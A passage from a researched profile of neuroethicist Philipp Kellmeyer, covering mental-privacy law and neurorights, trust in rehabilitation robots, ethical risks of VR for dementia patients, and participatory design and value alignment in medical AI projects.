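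She needs the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for that. It applies because her account links the recordings to her, and it lets her request a copy or ask the company to delete them. Stricter rules apply to health data, but the company may argue that a focus score is not about health. If the company removes her name and treats the recordings as anonymous, it may claim the GDPR no longer applies, although someone might still identify her from the signal. If the company has already trained a program on her recordings, it can delete them and keep the program.

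A new human right to mental privacy would not by itself close these gaps, because human rights treaties mainly bind states. She would still need a statute that imposes duties on the company, or a judge willing to interpret the existing statute in light of the new right. Adding brain data to the GDPR's list of sensitive data would help her more directly. But the company could still use her recordings with her explicit consent, so lawmakers would have to prohibit the worst uses outright. Kellmeyer is right, at least for a product like this, that the most urgent work is in ordinary law.

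### *Minding Rights*

Kellmeyer's claim that existing rights are sufficient needed a closer legal examination than he had given it. *Minding rights* (Ligthart, Ienca and colleagues, 2023) provided much of it. Kellmeyer was the last of its 19 authors and the corresponding author. The group included Ligthart and Bublitz from one side of the debate and Ienca and Andorno from the other, and took no position on whether new rights are necessary.

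The authors examined how far human rights law already protects three interests. Kellmeyer wrote little about the third, cognitive liberty, in his chapter. Cognitive liberty means control over one's own mental life, and many writers take it to include both a right to refuse neurotechnology and a right to use it.

| Interest | What it protects against | Basis in existing human rights law |
|---|---|---|
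| Mental integrity | Interference with a person's mind | Explicit in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, the American Convention on Human Rights and the UN disability convention |
| Mental privacy | Access to a person's mind | Implicit in the rights to privacy, freedom of thought and freedom of expression |
| Cognitive liberty | Loss of control over one's own mental life | No explicit basis |

Freedom of expression is on the list because it includes the freedom not to express oneself. A person could invoke it against a device that transmits what she has chosen not to say. Courts have rarely considered this freedom, so nobody knows how much protection it would give her.

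Ligthart and colleagues also define mental integrity more simply than Kellmeyer had. They compare it to bodily integrity, which protects against certain kinds of interference with the body. One can be violated without the other. Stimulating someone's brain through the scalp without her consent, for example, may seriously interfere with her mind while doing little or nothing to her body. This definition does not depend on a theory of unified experience, but it still leaves open which influences are wrongful. Ligthart and colleagues note that people constantly influence each other's beliefs and feelings, and that the right must leave room for honest persuasion.

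The conservative camp is also divided. Some of its members think courts must interpret old rights in new ways to cover neurotechnology, while others think even that is unnecessary. The authors had met the second view more often in policy discussions than in academic writing. Kellmeyer is closer to the first view, since he thinks the existing rights provide a foundation that others must build on. The paper's findings support him most on mental integrity, which several treaties already name, and least on cognitive liberty, which a court would have to derive from other rights.

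### New laws and the UNESCO recommendation

Chile has gone furthest in the reformers' direction. In 2021 it amended its constitution to require special legal protection for brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court heard a case like the headband example. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment, had bought an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv and objected to the company keeping his brain data. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms and that it used anonymised data for research. The court ordered Emotiv to delete his data.

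Kellmeyer had doubted that creating new rights would be enough to make them enforceable, and the case is good evidence that a constitutional right can be. But the judges also relied on older constitutional guarantees of psychological integrity and privacy, and on a statute that requires consent to scientific research, so a court might have reached the same result without the amendment.

Several US states have instead changed ordinary privacy law, which is closer to what Kellmeyer recommended. In 2024, Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive data that their privacy laws protect, and Montana and Connecticut passed laws on neural data in 2025. These laws give companies specific duties, but California's definition of neural data excludes information inferred from non-neural data. The new category therefore does not cover a person's mood when a company infers it from her typing.

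UNESCO adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent, warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity, and advises against non-therapeutic use in children. Like Kellmeyer, UNESCO starts from human rights and asks governments to turn general principles into rules for particular settings. Kellmeyer had listed UNESCO declarations among the instruments a governance system would need. But the recommendation is not binding, so the woman with the headband could not sue under it, and by Kellmeyer's own standard it becomes useful to her only when a legislature acts on it.

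There is no evidence that Kellmeyer influenced the recommendation or any of these laws. Ienca had a more direct role. The Technical University of Munich's announcement *Marcello Ienca elected President of the International Neuroethics Society* (2025) lists him as a member of UNESCO's expert group on the subject.

### The International Neuroethics Society

Kellmeyer and Ienca also worked together in the International Neuroethics Society, a professional association for researchers and practitioners interested in the ethics of brain science. Kellmeyer has been a member of its board since November 2020. He stood again in 2023 for a three-year term, according to the society's *Board of Directors*, and the society confirmed that November that he would continue.

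Kellmeyer and Ienca co-chaired the programme committee for the International Neuroethics Society's 2025 conference in Munich, its first annual meeting in Europe. Both gave opening remarks. In the first session, experts from bodies including UNESCO and the Council of Europe discussed policy on neurotechnology and AI, according to the society's *Neuroethics 2025*.

Kellmeyer was still on the board in August 2025, and probably remained there in mid-2026. The International Neuroethics Society's *New and returning appointees to the Board of Directors* (2026), published that June, does not list him among the departing members. His three-year term was due to end in October 2026, but the society now starts new terms in spring, so it may have extended his until 2027.

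## Robots, virtual reality and the professorship in Mannheim

The neurorights debate was about devices that read or alter the brain. From 2018, Kellmeyer also wrote about health technology that does neither, starting with robots that coach patients through exercises and with virtual reality (VR), in which a headset surrounds the user with a computer-generated scene.

### Trust in a rehabilitation robot

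After a stroke, a patient may have to repeat an arm movement hundreds of times to regain it. A socially assistive robot gives instructions and encouragement during this practice, for instance by congratulating a patient for sorting coloured beakers correctly. In August 2018 Kellmeyer published an article in *Science Robotics* on what would make such robots trustworthy. His co-authors were Oliver Müller and two researchers from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, Ronit Feingold-Polak and Shelly Levy-Tzedek.

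According to the University of Freiburg's *Robots as Tools and Partners in Rehabilitation* (2018), trust in robots matters because rehabilitation patients depend on a reliable relationship with their therapist. In an interview with the engineering magazine Tech Briefs, Kellmeyer named three conditions for this trust. The robot must behave safely. Patient and robot must share a goal and be able to predict each other's behaviour. They must also adapt to each other, which means the robot has to notice when the patient is tired or losing motivation, and the patient has to learn how the robot works.

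The team asked designers to draw on philosophy and developmental psychology as well as engineering, and to build robots that can detect what a patient is trying to do and why. A robot that adjusts to a patient's physical or language difficulties would spare them frustration. Kellmeyer suggested that such a robot could infer a patient's mood from the melody of their speech.

These demands conflict. The robot needs machine learning to adapt to one person, but a program that keeps learning is harder for the patient to predict. Kellmeyer told Tech Briefs that smarter robots would probably be more trustworthy, but that their intelligence could also create "accountability gaps" after a serious error, the problem he had described for brain implants in 2016. He thought existing safety rules worked well for ordinary robots but was unsure whether they would be enough for robots that learn. A robot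 that listens for mood also collects intimate data, which he had warned against in the case of brain recordings three months earlier.

His example of a good use keeps a human therapist involved. A patient with a severe movement disorder lives in a rural area with too few physiotherapists. A therapist first works with the patient and the robot for a few sessions so that the patient learns to trust the robot. The robot then takes over the repetitive exercises, and the therapist returns once or twice a week to motivate the patient. Here the robot fills a gap in care, but where there is no shortage, a health insurer could use the same arrangement to cut a patient's hours with a therapist.

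Kellmeyer and his co-authors, including Langer and Feingold-Polak, followed the article with a review, *Trust in socially assistive robots*. They noted that researchers had studied trust in automated systems such as self-driving cars, but not in social robots for rehabilitation. They adapted a general model of trust between people and robots to patients recovering from a stroke. A 2022 interview study, *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, built on their framework. In this account, patients must trust the robot both as a therapeutic tool and as a social partner, so it needs gestures and facial expressions as well as technical competence.

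### Virtual reality and dementia

In November 2017, Kellmeyer presented a poster on the ethics of immersive virtual reality (VR) in neurology and psychiatry, which the University of Freiburg records as one of the top abstracts at that year's meeting of the International Neuroethics Society. He developed the subject with the Zurich bioethicist Nikola Biller-Andorno and Gerben Meynen in a four-page comment in *Nature Medicine*, *Ethical tensions of virtual reality treatment in vulnerable patients* (2019). By then, clinicians were already testing VR as a treatment for eating disorders, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and patients in forensic psychiatry.

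A nursing home resident with dementia may grow calmer when a VR headset shows her the surroundings she used to live in. If she can't tell that the scene is simulated, she may believe she is at home. Kellmeyer accepted that VR can help such patients, but called it a serious intrusion on their autonomy if they can no longer distinguish reality from fiction, according to esanum's *A look at ethical problems in Virtual Reality*.

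He saw three main risks:

- A treatment may work only because it deceives the patient, which restricts her autonomy and may offend her dignity.
- VR may change people's behaviour in ways they cannot escape.
- Users may become attached to virtual characters they take for real people, and withdraw from the real world.

The second risk depends heavily on the patient. Most users can take the headset off, but a person with advanced dementia may not know that she is wearing one, and a forensic patient may fear that refusing treatment will delay his release. The third risk seems to conflict with the robot article, which encouraged a bond between patient and machine. The two positions are compatible if the stroke patient knows that the robot is a robot and uses it for a limited course of exercises. But a friendly robot in a dementia ward would raise the same worry as a virtual character.

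Deception alone does not rule out VR. Carers already comfort people with dementia without correcting every false belief, and the alternative to a simulated home may be a sedative with worse side effects. The woman could also have agreed to the treatment while she still understood it. Without that agreement, staff would need to know whether she is distressed when the scene ends, and whether a walk or a visit would calm her just as well. Kellmeyer said the cognitive and emotional effects of VR on patients had hardly been studied, so in 2019 staff had little evidence to guide them.

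In a summary with the same title as the comment, the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine in Zurich stresses that ethical priorities must fit the vulnerabilities of each group of patients. Kellmeyer and his co-authors also wanted developers to involve patients early. He called for a move from "developer-driven to patient-driven innovations", and thought technology should be used only for problems that politics or society cannot solve. By that standard, a nursing home should not buy headsets to make up for a staff shortage.

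### From the Freiburg lab to Mannheim

In 2018 Kellmeyer was still working in Tonio Ball's neurotechnology group at the University Medical Center Freiburg. Since November 2019 he has led a lab in the same department, neurosurgery. It began as the Neuroethics and AI Ethics Lab, with partial funding from the Klaus Tschira Foundation, a German science foundation, and became the Human-Technology Interaction Lab in 2022. Neither university's page on him explains the change, but the new name better suits work on robots and headsets. In 2021/22 he was also a fellow of an international academy on intelligence and AI run by UBIAS, a network of university institutes for advanced study.

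He became a junior professor in Mannheim in September 2023. In Germany, junior professors can teach and lead research independently without first completing a habilitation, the traditional second thesis. The post usually lasts up to six years, with an evaluation partway through, and leads to a permanent chair only if it has a tenure track. The University of Freiburg translates his title as "Assistant Professor". In August 2026 the University of Mannheim still listed him as a junior professor and head of the Freiburg lab.

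Kellmeyer joined the Data and Web Science Group, part of the School of Business Informatics and Mathematics, where he teaches computing students. The University of Mannheim's *New at the faculty* describes his aim as aligning digital health with "human needs and values" by studying what users need and which needs they prioritize. His first course, in winter 2023, was a lecture on the concepts, methods and applications of responsible AI. In spring 2024 he lectured on digital health technologies and taught an exercise in which students used design methods to create health applications with others.

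The university calls his approach "participatory and partaking-oriented", the second term being a literal translation of the German *teilhabeorientiert*. Heizmann, Gleim and Kellmeyer (2025) explain the difference in *Partizipative Ansätze in der Entwicklung von KI-Anwendungen in der Medizin*. Participation means an active say in decisions, whereas *Teilhabe* means access to what society offers, whether or not a person helped to shape it. A blind patient who can use a hospital's app has *Teilhabe*, and she participates if she also helps to decide what the app does. Kellmeyer and his co-authors argue that each depends on the other. Without participation, developers tend to build for privileged groups, and people who only have access must accept the technology as it is.

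To judge how much say people have, they adapt the "ladder of participation", which Sherry Arnstein published in 1969 for citizens' involvement in public planning:

| Step | Influence of the people affected | Example in medical AI |
|---|---|---|
| No participation | None | Developers train and introduce a triage system without users |
| Token participation | They give feedback that binds nobody | A patient survey with no effect on the system |
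| Co-determination | They influence some aspects | Users help design the interface |
| Partnership | They decide as equals | Nurses and developers create an assistance system together |
| Community-led | They have far-reaching power to decide | A community runs a research project on better care |

### Three projects

Heizmann, Gleim and Kellmeyer draw their examples from three projects they take part in. In one of these, KIPA, researchers are developing an AI dialogue system for radiology that explains medical terms and answers patients' questions before they consent to a procedure. In the first round, the researchers interviewed potential users and watched them try a prototype while thinking aloud. This shows where someone gets stuck, which a later questionnaire can miss. The researchers then sorted the comments by theme. Users wanted plain language and explanations in more than one medium,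 for example pictures as well as text. The researchers planned to build these requirements into later versions and refine them in design workshops.

The findings are sensible but modest, and Heizmann and colleagues do not say how many people took part or whether patients understood their procedure better. The second omission matters more for a consent tool, because a patient can enjoy a conversation and still misunderstand the risk. German law also requires a doctor or a suitably trained colleague to explain a procedure orally, so the system could prepare patients for that conversation but not replace it.

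KIDELIR concerns delirium, a sudden and usually reversible disturbance of attention and thinking. It may affect up to half of the patients on surgical and internal-medicine wards, according to the University of Freiburg's *Hybrid AI System for Delirium Risk Prediction* (2026). The software is meant to calculate each patient's risk from routine hospital data, alert nurses when the risk passes a threshold, and recommend preventive measures. In workshops and interviews, nurses and doctors said they wanted a system that would reduce their workload, help the professions communicate and make clear who is responsible for what. Some feared that colleagues would treat it as an "epistemic authority", a source whose judgement nobody questions.

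Their views matter, for example, in choosing the threshold for an alert. Suppose 20 of 100 patients will develop delirium, and the software flags 80 per cent of them but also 20 per cent of the others. Nurses would then receive 16 correct alerts and 16 false ones. A lower threshold would catch more patients but create more work. Statistics can measure this trade-off, but the people who do the work and bear the risk are better placed to judge which error is worse. In 2026 KIDELIR was one of five finalists, from around 100 projects, for a health prize awarded on behalf of the Robert Bosch Foundation. The prize honours promising concepts, so being a finalist is not evidence that the software prevents delirium.

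The third project, PRIVETDIS, is also about mental privacy. It involves people with disabilities in every phase of neurotechnology research, from choosing the questions to evaluating the results. This could provide some of the evidence on attitudes to mental privacy that Kellmeyer's 2022 chapter lacked. People who depend on a device to communicate may weigh privacy against usefulness differently from the academics who write about it.

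### Objections to participatory design

*AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026) repeats critics' objection that developers often invoke participation to legitimise systems they have already designed, without sharing authority over the design. Heizmann and colleagues agree that many projects consult people without letting them decide anything, and say participation must not become a checklist for gaining acceptance. Their own ladder is a useful test of their projects. PRIVETDIS stands fairly high on it because participants help to set the questions. KIPA looks closer to the middle, since its users commented on a prototype, and the article does not say whether they could have rejected the idea of an AI dialogue altogether.

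Small and unrepresentative groups are another weakness. Workshops tend to attract motivated, educated people who are comfortable with technology, and leave out many older people and people with disabilities. Heizmann and colleagues recommend recruiting missing groups directly instead of waiting for volunteers, and want developers to check data and predictions for bias together with the people affected. These are good recommendations, but developers also need large statistical tests. Ten patients can reveal a problem that no engineer had thought of, but they can't show how common it is, and a program can still perform badly for a group that was well represented in the workshop.

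Participation also takes time and money, some of it the participants' own. They rarely receive fair payment, and someone with a physical disability may need far more effort just to attend. The authors propose compensation, childcare, travel expenses, accessible venues and flexible hours. They also suggest online workshops and digital platforms to reach more people. These could save a disabled participant a difficult journey, but they could also exclude the people with little digital experience whom the authors most want to recruit. Projects would therefore have to offer both online and in-person formats, which raises the cost again. The authors call for long-term funding so that clinics and universities don't have to rebuild these arrangements for every project.

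The article also returns to trust, seven years after the robot paper. Heizmann and colleagues say reliability is necessary for trust but not sufficient, because people also have expectations about fairness and who answers for mistakes. They propose starting with "trust mapping", in which patients and staff agree on the values that would make a system trustworthy. Developers would choose explanations that fit those values, and everyone involved would settle in advance who is responsible when something fails. Mixed teams would later audit false alarms and fairness and publish the results. The agreement on responsibility is a practical response to the accountability gap, though it could not override liability law. The audits are essential, because a good process could otherwise persuade people to trust a poor system.

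### What he means by value alignment

The University of Mannheim names value alignment, trust and responsibility as the focus of his research. In AI safety, value alignment usually means getting a system to pursue the goals that people intend it to have. With language models, developers do much of this in training, for example by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Kellmeyer seems to use the term mainly for the earlier question of whose values a medical system should serve and who gets to decide. His 2024 chapter *Beyond participation* is subtitled "towards a community-led approach to value alignment of AI in medicine". Heizmann and colleagues, who cite the chapter, also put community leadership at the top of their ladder.

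Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, take a similar position on language models. They argue that current methods mostly reflect the preferences of a narrow group and impose them on a wide range of users, and they want alignment to allow for context, pluralism and participation.

Agreement on values does not solve the technical problem. Nurses might agree that a delirium program should miss as few patients as possible, and engineers might train it on hospital records with that goal. But staff often overlook delirium in patients who become quiet and drowsy rather than agitated, so the program could learn to predict which cases staff record and miss the quiet ones. Participation helps if a nurse points this out, but engineers still have to find better data and test the result.

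Kellmeyer has said little about large language models in medicine. The 2025 article mentions generative AI only in its outlook, as one reason the demands on participatory development will probably grow. These models make participation harder because a patient can test a fixed set of explanations in a workshop but not every answer a chatbot might give. There is no sign that he has taken a public position on risks from advanced AI, such as a loss of human control. The press items in the University of Mannheim's expert database, under *Prof. Dr. Philipp Kellmeyer, M.Phil*, end in July 2021 and concern medical AI, brain-computer interfaces and virtual reality.
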